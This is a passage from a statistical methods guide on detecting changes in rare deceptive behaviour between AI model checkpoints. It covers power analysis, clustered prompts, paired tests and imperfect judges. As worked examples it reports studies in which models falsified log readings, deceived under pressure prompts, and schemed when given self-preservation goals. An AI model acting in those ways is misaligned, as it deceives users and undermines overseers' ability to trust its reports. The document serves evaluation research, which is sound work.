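Here $X_2$ is the number of events from the new checkpoint, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two sample sizes. This is the conditional binomial test, which *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) describes for event counts. The formula does not include the base rate, so the test works the same way whatever that rate is, as *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out.

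Like the conditional binomial test, Fisher's exact test fixes the total number of events, but it treats them as drawn without replacement from the finite pool of samples. This makes little difference when events are rare. If two runs of 500 samples each produce seven events, all from the new checkpoint, the two-sided p-value is 0.0156 with the conditional binomial test and 0.0153 with Fisher's test.

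With equal samples from both checkpoints, the conditional test requires these counts for significance at the two-sided 5% level:

| Events from the old checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest events needed from the new one | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 36 |

So a jump from no events to five isn't significant, however many samples lie behind it.

Both tests are cautious when events are few. With seven events in total, only a 7–0 split raises an alarm, and chance produces one 1.6% of the time. This is well below the permitted 5%, so the tests lose power. Unconditional exact tests recover some of that power by considering every total that could have occurred. In one comparison from *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025), with 50 samples per group and true rates of 1% and 15%, Fisher's test had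 64% power and the best unconditional tests had 81%. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) also finds that unconditional tests are generally more powerful. For event counts, Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, propose an alternative that has more power than the conditional test and almost always respects the false-alarm limit.

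The loss of power is much smaller at the sample size the developer is planning. With 4,670 samples per checkpoint, Fisher's test has about 76% power to detect the doubling, and reaching 80% takes about 5,060. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) describes the same trade-off between planning with the conditional test, which guarantees the power but uses more units than necessary, and planning with the normal approximation, which uses fewer but may fall slightly short. An 8% increase in samples is modest, so the developer might as well use Fisher's test, which any statistics package includes.

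Statistical packages differ in how they make an exact test two-sided, and the difference can decide a close case. In the guide to the *exactci* package, Fay (2026) compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000. The standard function in the R programming language adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one and gives p = 0.042. Another common method, doubling the smaller tail, gives about 0.06. A developer who had not chosen a method in advance could report whichever result was more convenient.

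The conditional test also helps when the base rate, which the sample-size formula requires, hasn't been measured yet. If the assistant's true base rate were 0.25% rather than 0.5%, detecting a doubling would take about 9,400 samples per checkpoint, and a developer who stopped at 4,670 would have much less power than planned. The developer can instead sample the two checkpoints in equal numbers until they have produced 72 events in total. The test then has about 81% power to detect a doubling at any low base rate. This works only if the developer doesn't look at how the events divide between the checkpoints until sampling ends.

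### The smallest change a fixed test can detect

Often the number of prompts is already settled. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) observes that researchers usually inherit a benchmark's size from its dataset instead of choosing it to reach a given power. The useful calculation then runs the other way, from the sample size to the minimum detectable change, the smallest change that the design detects with a stated power. At 80% power and a two-sided 5% limit, it is 2.8 standard errors of the difference:

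$$\delta_{\min}=2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Because $p_2=p_1+\delta_{\min}$ also appears on the right-hand side, the developer has to solve the equation by trial and error or with software. Using the old rate for both terms makes the test look better than it is, because the noise grows with the new rate. With 500 samples per checkpoint and a base rate of 0.5%, this shortcut gives a smallest detectable rise to about 1.75%, while the full calculation gives 2.7%, more than five times the base rate. With 2,000 samples, the developer could detect a rise to 1.35%, and with 10,000, to 0.82%.

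Rules of thumb from capability testing are a poor guide to sample sizes for rare behaviours. Miller gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Three points is a small difference for models that get a large share of questions right, but it would be a sevenfold rise for the coding assistant. With 1,000 samples per checkpoint, the smallest detectable rise is from 0.5% to about 1.85%.

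A comparison that finds no change means little without this number. *Phantom Gains* recommends that researchers report the power of every null comparison, and Kaur's proposed reporting template includes a minimum detectable effect fixed before the evaluation, so that nobody can choose a more flattering one afterwards. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides the closed-form power calculation, along with Wilson and exact intervals. When the expected counts are low, it is worth checking the formula by simulation, which involves drawing event counts at the two assumed rates a few thousand times, applying the planned test to each pair, and recording how often it detects the change.

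### An audit of eight safety test suites

Kaur used simulation of this kind to audit eight widely used safety test suites, running 8,000 repetitions for each combination of rates and sample size. The audit asked whether each suite was large enough to show that a model's rate of harmful output had halved from 1% to 0.5%, which is the coding assistant's problem in reverse. None came close to 80% power:

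| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The figures come from a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, the normal approximation puts the range at roughly 10% to 47%.

The audit considers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the same 1% rate for every suite, although they measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Power also depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

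A suite can be too small to compare two models and still put a useful limit on one of them. Zero harmful outputs in AdvBench's 520 prompts put the rate below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Kaur goes further and measures how strongly a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief between two hypotheses, a rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5%. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a clean run of 520 it is

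$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^{520}\approx\frac{1}{14}$$

so the clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. In bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, this is 3.8. A run with exactly one harmful output carries 2.8 bits, and Kaur concludes that at this rate a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure.

That conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, because in this comparison both results favour the lower rate. A rate of 1% predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and a rate of 0.5% predicts between two and three, so even a single failure favours 0.5%, by a factor of about 7. Kaur's paper notes this reversal, but the headline comparison does not make it obvious. Each further failure roughly doubles the odds of the 1% rate, and the evidence favours that rate once there are four failures. The developer therefore has no reason to be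 alarmed by one false claim in 520 responses.

At lower rates, a clean run provides less evidence relative to a failure. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides only 0.4 bits of evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. A run with one failure provides 0.6 bits for the higher rate. If the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, a run with one failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run.

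All these figures treat every prompt as an independent draw, which is doubtful for AdvBench. *Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of safety datasets, found that over 45% of its prompts were near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. Discarding all of those would leave about 286 prompts, reduce the power from about 23% to about 17%, and raise the upper limit after a clean run from 0.57% to about 1%. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, and a clean run on those 57 or so would give an upper limit of around 5%. Only 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicated at the looser threshold.

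Those calculations are pessimistic, since a developer would keep one prompt from each group of duplicates, and similar wording does not guarantee similar behaviour. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives a less extreme example. It counts 162 effectively distinct queries among its 200, which makes intervals based on all 200 too narrow by a factor of 1.11. Kaur acknowledges the problem and notes that correlated prompts make an audit more likely to find no cases, whatever the true rate. The audit's power figures, already low, are therefore probably too high.

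### A power analysis from a deception study

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) is one of the few studies of deception that publish a power analysis. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play simple two-player games in which a model chooses an action and sends the other player a message about it. They counted a trial as misrepresentation if the message contradicted the action, and checked whether misrepresentation was more common when it could benefit the model.

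Before collecting data, they calculated that they needed 138 trials per condition to detect an effect size of 0.3 with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm limit. They ran 144, so that each of 48 ways of ordering the prompt appeared three times. The effect size is Cohen's $h$, the usual measure for this kind of calculation:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}$$

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a given difference is easier to detect. By convention 0.3 is a small-to-medium effect, and Taylor and Bergen chose it because they had no firm expectation of the effect's size. An effect of 0.3 is a rise from 50% to about 65%, from 1% to about 6%, or from the coding assistant's 0.5% to nearly 5%. When the behaviour is rare, a small-to-medium effect is therefore a sixfold increase or more. The doubling from 0.5% to 1% has an effect size of only 0.06.

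They do not say whether the calculation assumed a one-sided or two-sided test, but the number of trials settles it. The sample size per group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+0.84)^2}{h^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test and 1.645 for a one-sided one. With $h=0.3$, the two-sided version gives 175 and the one-sided version gives 138. As a check on the formula, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports needing 393 per group for an effect size of 0.2, which matches the two-sided version exactly.

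A one-sided plan suits the study because the researchers registered directional hypotheses in advance and used one-sided tests in the results. Choosing one-sided tests also made almost no difference to the findings. Across the four main comparisons, Taylor and Bergen report 34 significant differences for individual models before correcting for multiple tests. Only one of these, the effect of turn order on Google's Gemma 3 12B, would have missed the 5% threshold in a two-sided test, where its p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.0502.

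The design worked because misrepresentation was common in these games, reaching roughly half of all trials for some models. The non-significant results are harder to interpret, because a test with 144 trials per condition would miss a rise in a model's rate from 1% to 4% nearly half the time. It would miss the rise more often with the continuity correction that Taylor and Bergen applied, which makes the test stricter when counts are small.

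## Allowing for prompt wording and repeated samples of the same prompt

The figure of 4,670 samples per checkpoint assumes that the samples are independent, as they would be if the developer drew 4,670 different coding tasks at random and ran each one once. But the developer may have only a few hundred tasks and run each several times, perhaps with varied wording. Ten runs of one task usually give less information than one run of each of ten tasks. Some changes of wording also move the deception rate far more than the doubling the developer is looking for.

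### Wording that changes the situation

Apollo Research ran its log-falsification test with two kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. The weaker kind contained a goal in the form "Your goal is X", and the stronger kind contained a statement that nothing else mattered. GPT-5 reported false readings in 3.4% of runs with the weaker prompt and 21% with the stronger one, while o3 did so in 0% and 1%. GPT-5's rate was therefore about 3 percentage points higher than o3's with the weaker prompt and 20 points higher with the stronger one.

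The stronger statement differs in meaning from the weaker one because it implies that honesty doesn't matter if it conflicts with the goal. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 typically treated the goal as overriding its default honesty. A developer who switched from one statement to the other between checkpoints would be comparing behaviour in two different situations.

Xu and colleagues built this distinction into their benchmark. Each task has a neutral version and a second version with the same facts and tools that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checking or a conflict between goals. The additions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate on tool-use tasks from 2.2% to 36.8%. They also reversed the ranking of two models on long tasks. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral versions and Claude Opus 5 in 58%, but with the additions Grok 4.5 deceived in 99.6% and Claude Opus 5 in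 83%.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) separately varied an agent's goal, pressure, hints and oversight in *SchemeArena*, a set of 400 scenarios. Giving the agent a long-term goal, such as preserving itself, sharply raised the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing a misaligned goal) in all five agents they tested. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given such a goal and a hint, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Everyday wording may matter less. Elstner, summarising a study of scheming in four realistic settings, reports that prompt snippets designed to encourage goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but snippets from real products rarely did.

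The developer should report a separate rate for each situation, because an average over several situations depends on how many prompts of each kind the test happens to include.

### Wording that keeps the situation

A paraphrase changes only the wording of a prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires variants of a prompt to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. In tests of deception, the goal, the stakes, the model's permissions and the oversight must also stay the same. "Fix the failing tests and tell me when you're done" and "Please repair the tests that fail, then let me know" meet that standard. A version adding that tonight's release depends on the tests would not, because it raises the stakes.

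Few studies directly measure how deception rates vary across paraphrases. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) come close in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. They gave 16 models logic puzzles about who can contact whom, and looked for cases in which a model failed a long question but correctly answered a simpler one contained in it. To keep any one phrasing from driving the results, they had a language model reword the question in each of 1,000 problems without changing the facts. This spreads the effect of wording across the problems, but doesn't by itself show how large that effect is. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests seven models on software tasks, comparing English with Chinese prompts, and neutral prompts with ones that add rewards or pressure. The changes did not move every model's deception rate in the same direction.

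Studies of accuracy disagree about how much wording matters. Messing tried four wordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. Messing also cites *Brittlebench* (2026) for the finding that changes which preserve a prompt's meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance, though *Brittlebench* treats its figure for wording as an upper bound. With estimates this far apart, and none of them for deception, the developer has to measure the effect on the coding assistant directly. (The judge's instructions have a wording too, and *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that varying them alone moved one model's harmful-response rate between 13.3% and 37.5%.)

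Wording is most troublesome when every prompt shares it, as when a developer puts the same instruction about progress reports in front of all 500 tasks. Suppose the developer applies $V$ wordings of that instruction to each of $N$ tasks and runs each combination $R$ times. Leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, Messing's formula for the variance of the estimated rate becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

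The second term covers a wording's general effect on all tasks, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it. The third covers effects a wording has only on particular tasks. If the developer can run each task ten times, using ten wordings once each is therefore at least as good as using one wording ten times. Both checkpoints should get the same wordings so that any effect they share cancels in the comparison, although a difference like the one between GPT-5 and o3 would remain.

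### Why repeated samples of one prompt are worth less

Much of the current advice on error bars for language-model tests goes back to Miller, who treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population and applies methods long used in other sciences. An observed rate therefore varies by chance with both the prompts chosen and the responses the model happens to give. Running the same prompt again reduces only the variation from the responses.

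Suppose the assistant makes a false claim 10% of the time on one in 20 coding tasks, and never on the others. The overall rate is 0.5%, as in the developer's case. If a randomly chosen task produces a false claim, it must be one of the risky ones, so the chance of a false claim on the next run of that task is 10% instead of 0.5%. Samples of the same task are correlated because they share the features that make it risky or safe.

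The usual measure is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variance among single samples that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same deception rate and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. In the example, it is about 0.1.

To see what this costs, take $m$ samples of one prompt, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Their average has variance $\sigma^2/m$ if they are independent. When they are correlated, each pair of samples adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$, and the total becomes

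$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,]$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. With 500 prompts sampled 10 times each and $\rho=0.1$, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the developer's 5,000 samples are equivalent to 5,000 / 1.9, or about 2,630, independent ones. Sampling each prompt 100 times would raise the total to 50,000 but the effective number to only about 4,590. With 500 prompts, the effective number cannot exceed 500 / 0.1 = 5,000, however many times the developer samples each prompt.

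The loss is larger when deception is concentrated in fewer prompts. If one task in 100 leads to a false claim half the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is still 0.5%, but $\rho$ is about 0.5. The same 5,000 samples then give only as much information as about 910 independent samples.

The correlation $\rho$ also depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they contained. A developer can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot with at least two samples per prompt. The variance of the prompts' observed rates includes response noise, so the developer subtracts the average within-prompt variance divided by $m$. Dividing the remainder by the total variance of a single sample gives $\rho$.

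Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) to remove response noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. If a model makes a false claim in 10% of runs of a task, it would probably give the same honest report on every run at temperature zero, and the measured rate of false claims could fall to zero.

### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

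If the developer draws new prompts for each checkpoint, one of them may get more risky tasks by luck. Running both checkpoints on the same prompts and analysing the difference for each prompt removes that luck. This is a paired comparison. With $N$ prompts and $m$ samples per prompt from each checkpoint, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_B-\hat p_A)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\omega^2+\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{m}\right]$$

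Here $A$ is the old checkpoint and $B$ is the new one. $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the response noise, which is the variance of single samples of the same prompt, averaged over prompts. $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true change $x_B-x_A$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a prompt's underlying deception rates under the two checkpoints.

Suppose both checkpoints have a single-sample variance of $\sigma^2$ and $\rho=0.1$. With 10 samples per prompt and no pairing, each checkpoint contributes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 times $\sigma^2/N$, for a total of 0.38. If every prompt's rate shifts by the same amount, $\omega^2$ is zero and pairing reduces the variance to 0.18, or by 53%. With one sample per prompt, pairing reduces it only from 2 to 1.8, or by 10%, because 90% of the variance is then response noise. Pairing doesn't remove this noise, since the two checkpoints' responses vary independently.

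Prompts that react differently to the new checkpoint reduce the gain. If $r$ is the correlation between the prompts' rates under the two checkpoints, pairing removes this much of the variance:

| Correlation $r$ | 10 samples per prompt | 1 sample per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Training lowers $r$ when it removes false claims on some tasks and introduces them on others. If the new checkpoint's false claims are unrelated to the tasks that used to cause them, pairing adds no statistical power.

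An equal shift on every prompt is unlikely when most rates are close to zero. A more natural assumption is that every prompt's rate doubles, so risky prompts rise by more percentage points than safe ones. Then $\omega^2$ is above zero, but the unpaired variance is also larger, and with 10 samples per prompt, pairing again removes about 53% of that variance. To detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1% with 80% power, the developer would need about 545 prompts sampled 10 times per checkpoint with pairing, or 1,170 without it. With one sample per prompt, a paired comparison would need about 4,050 prompts.

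When each prompt has one sample per checkpoint, the standard paired test is McNemar's, which Chandrahas's *evalci* includes as an option. It ignores prompts on which the checkpoints agree and tests whether, on the rest, either checkpoint is equally likely to be the one that made the false claim. If the rate doubled on every prompt, 4,670 prompts would yield about 23 false claims from the old checkpoint and 47 from the new one, with both making one on about five prompts. The test would then compare roughly 18 prompts on which only the old checkpoint made a false claim with 42 on which only the new one did, which is not very different from comparing 23 with 47.

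Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separately measured the noise from prompts (data noise) and from responses (prediction noise). Across more than 100,000 pairs, covering every possible pairing of models on many tests, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two in a paired comparison, so averaging several answers to each question helped a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowered this to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

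Wang also used 500 coding problems to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. The later versions differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison with one answer per problem, and by 3.5 standard errors after Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints. For deception, this averaging would also smooth out a rise that appeared at only one checkpoint.

Wang's results all concern whether answers are correct, and one of the shortcuts would mislead a developer measuring rare deception. Wang recommends $p(1-p)$ as a rough estimate of the paired variance with one answer per question. This works when $\rho$ is about 0.5, as Wang's model of question difficulty implies. At $\rho=0.1$, the paired variance is $1.8\,p(1-p)$ even if every prompt shifts alike, so the shortcut would underestimate it by 44%.

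### Dividing a fixed budget

If new prompts take no effort to obtain, the developer should run each one once, because for a given number of samples the design effect is smallest when $m=1$. A company that can draw conversations from its own traffic is roughly in this position. Coding tasks with a working environment and a reliable way to check the assistant's claims take effort to build, so running each one several times can be worthwhile.

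Let $c_p$ be the cost of preparing a prompt and $c_s$ the cost of one sample. A budget $C$ pays for $N=C/(c_p+m\,c_s)$ prompts. Putting this into the variance of one checkpoint's rate gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{C}\left[\rho c_p+(1-\rho)c_s+\rho c_s m+\frac{(1-\rho)c_p}{m}\right]$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows as $m$ rises and the other shrinks, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of samples per prompt is therefore

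$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_s}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If preparing a prompt costs as much as 10 samples and $\rho=0.1$, this is $\sqrt{90}$, or between 9 and 10. With a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 samples, the developer could choose among these designs:

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Total samples | Worth in independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 909 | 909 |
| 3 | 769 | 2,308 | 1,920 |
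| 9 | 526 | 4,737 | 2,630 |
| 30 | 250 | 7,500 | 1,920 |
| 100 | 91 | 9,091 | 830 |

The number of samples per prompt doesn't have to be exact, since anything from 3 to 30 gives at least 73% of the best result. But the design with the most samples per prompt is the worst in the table.

For a paired comparison, each prompt needs $m$ samples from both checkpoints, and what matters is how differently the prompts react:

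$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{2c_s}\cdot\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{\omega^2}}$$

At the same costs, if every prompt's rate doubles from an average of 0.5%, the formula gives about 11 samples per prompt. As the change in rate becomes more similar across prompts, $\omega^2$ approaches zero and the formula gives ever more samples of ever fewer prompts. The developer shouldn't reduce the number of prompts to a handful, because that is too few to tell whether the change is similar across prompts in general.

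Messing compared adding prompts with repeating samples on MMLU, where error can be measured directly against an answer key. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and then wordings. Repeated samples are still useful up to a point for a developer whose set of prompts is fixed. With $\rho=0.1$, taking 10 samples per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by 81%, and the reduction cannot exceed 90% however many samples are taken.

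### These prompts or all such prompts

A developer who runs the same 500 tasks on every checkpoint usually wants to know whether the assistant's behaviour has changed across the much larger set of tasks that users might submit. Sometimes the developer wants to know only whether it has changed on those 500 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, separates these two targets. For capability tests, it calls accuracy on the fixed tasks benchmark accuracy and accuracy across the larger set generalized accuracy.

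For a claim about the 500 tasks themselves, the choice of tasks involves no luck and only response noise counts. A claim about all such tasks must also include the luck of having drawn these 500:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{these}}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{Nm}}\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{all}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]}$$

At a rate of 0.5% and $\rho=0.1$, the standard errors in percentage points are:

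| Samples per prompt | These 500 prompts | All such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

By repeating these prompts enough times, the developer can learn the rate on them almost exactly, but the uncertainty about other prompts stays at a tenth of a point or more. In a paired comparison, the standard error likewise includes $\omega^2$ only when the comparison is meant to cover all such prompts rather than just these. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

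The larger claim also requires prompts that resemble a random sample from the population in question. If the developer's own staff wrote all 500 tasks, the wider standard error accounts for variation among the tasks they might have written, but not for the difference between those tasks and what users ask for.

### Standard errors when few prompts produce events

The simplest way to get the right standard error for all such prompts is to compute one rate per prompt and treat those rates as the data. With the same number of samples for each prompt,

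$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed rate on prompt $i$. For a paired comparison, each prompt's difference takes the place of its rate. This is a clustered standard error, and it needs no separate estimate of $\rho$. Miller computed it for real tests that ask several questions about one passage or repeat a question in several languages. On the worst of them, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9.

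The cluster has to be the largest unit whose samples share a cause. If the developer writes 10 paraphrases of each of 50 coding tasks, there are 50 clusters rather than 500.

Suppose 500 prompts sampled 10 times each produce 25 false claims, a rate of 0.5%. If each claim comes from a different prompt, the clustered standard error is 0.10 points, the same as for independent samples. If five prompts produce five claims each, it is 0.22 points. A developer who published only the rate and the number of samples would hide this difference.

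Alternatively, the developer can resample by prompt, drawing 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeping all the samples for each one. The developer does this several thousand times, recomputing the change between checkpoints each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* includes a function for resampling whole clusters. *SWE-DeceptionBench* applied the same idea to its source cases when comparing neutral, reward and pressure conditions. All three intervals excluded zero for what it calls active deception, while those for passive deception included or touched zero.

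Both methods become unreliable when only a few prompts produce events. Resampling can't represent risky prompts that the developer never drew. If three prompts produced all the events, about 5% of the resampled sets contain none of those prompts, so the lower end of the interval for the rate falls to zero or close to it. If there were no events, the interval has no width.

A permutation test avoids some of these problems. If the two checkpoints are interchangeable, each prompt's difference was equally likely to have gone the other way, so the test flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often the total change is at least as large as the real one. Suppose the old checkpoint makes no false claims in 5,000 samples and the new one makes 25, all on the same five prompts. Treating the 25 false claims as independent coin tosses gives a p-value of about 6 in 100 million. The permutation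 test uses only the five prompts that differ, and the chance that all five signs agree is 2/32, so the p-value is 0.0625. The clustered standard error puts the rise 2.2 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold, but this overstates the evidence from five prompts. The developer can be nearly certain that the assistant has changed on those five tasks, but has only suggestive evidence about tasks in general.

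Hierarchical models use all the samples at once and estimate the differences between prompts along with the change between checkpoints. A typical one is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a+b\,c_j+u_i+v_i\,c_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the deception rate of checkpoint $j$ on prompt $i$, and $c_j$ is 0 for the old checkpoint and 1 for the new one. The term $b$ is the typical change, $u_i$ is how risky prompt $i$ is in general, and $v_i$ is its own extra reaction to the new checkpoint. The model assumes that the $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow normal distributions and estimates how widely they spread. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a simpler version, with a term like $u_i$ but none like $v_i$, to analyse repeated runs of the same prompts. For the developer, leaving out $v_i$ would mean assuming that all prompts react alike on this scale, and the interval for the change would be too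 narrow if they don't.

Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models of this family. According to NIST, these models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods on data from 22 language models and three capability benchmarks, but they require more assumptions. They also showed that results on two tests with the same average score can vary in different ways. A group of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments, but results varied more between questions on the table problems and more between repeated answers on the arguments. Repeated samples would therefore be more useful for the arguments.

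Those benchmarks had plenty of right and wrong answers, but 25 false claims in 5,000 samples give little information about how widely the $u_i$ spread and almost none about the $v_i$. A normal distribution also fits poorly if 19 prompts in 20 never lead to a false claim. And if one checkpoint has no false claims, the standard fitting method gives no finite estimate of $b$. A Bayesian version with a cautious starting assumption about each spread will still give an estimate, but it may depend heavily on that assumption, so the developer should refit the model with others. The developer also has to convert the result back into rates by averaging the predicted rates over prompts, because $b$ is a change in the log-odds for a single prompt.

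## Keeping scoring errors from imitating a change

The figure of 4,670 samples per checkpoint also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes. The judge, usually another language model, will miss some false claims and flag some honest reports. At baseline 199 reports in 200 are honest, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more flags than the deception does.

### How an imperfect judge alters the observed rate

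A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of deceptive responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of honest responses that it flags. If the underlying deception rate is $p$, the observed rate is

$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The developer observes a flag rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.45% at the old checkpoint and 0.9 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.89% at the new one. About 69% of the flags at the old checkpoint are false. With these observed rates, the sample-size formula gives about 13,000 samples per checkpoint.

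| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rates | Samples per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50% to 1.00% | 4,670 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.45% to 0.90% | 5,190 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.55% to 1.00% | 5,960 |
| 100% | 1% | 1.50% to 1.99% | 11,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.45% to 1.89% | 13,000 |

Missing a tenth of the false claims raises the requirement by only 11%. Most of the increase comes from the false positives.

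A judge like this one can look excellent in the developer's validation. If half of the validation transcripts are deceptive, 99% of its flags are correct, but if only 0.5% of transcripts are deceptive, 31% are correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for judges of medical AI agents. If 5% of cases contained a real fault, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, but if 1% did, only 25% would be correct.

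False flags can also overwhelm a product team. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. On a set of test cases, the company's judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were genuine. The team softened the scoring rules, chose a judge model for each type of failure, and for most types required several runs of the judge to agree before raising a flag. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were genuine.

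The coding assistant's developer could also accept lower sensitivity in exchange for fewer false positives. A stricter standard for flagging that lowered sensitivity to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.1% would cut the number of samples required from 13,000 to about 6,830. Voting across repeated runs, however, cannot correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, and the clinical judges gave the same verdict on a repeat 93.4% of the time.

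### When the error cancels and when it doesn't

If the judge's error rates are the same for both checkpoints, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$q_2-q_1=(s-f)(p_2-p_1)$$

When the assistant hasn't changed, the right-hand side is zero, so a constant judge doesn't cause extra false alarms. It only shrinks real changes, here from 0.5 points to 0.445, and adds noise.

The ratio of the two rates is distorted more, because both rates include the same false positives. When the coding assistant's true rate doubles, the observed rate rises by only 31%. The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 may have the same problem. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), 81% of the flags from OpenAI's monitor were correct, and the monitor caught 84% of cases. The share of correct flags depends on how common deception is, so if the monitor's error rates were constant,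 that share can't have been 81% for both models. If it was 81% for o3, the flagged rates of 4.8% and 2.1% would correspond to underlying rates of about 4.6% and 1.4%, a larger improvement than the one in the flagged rates.

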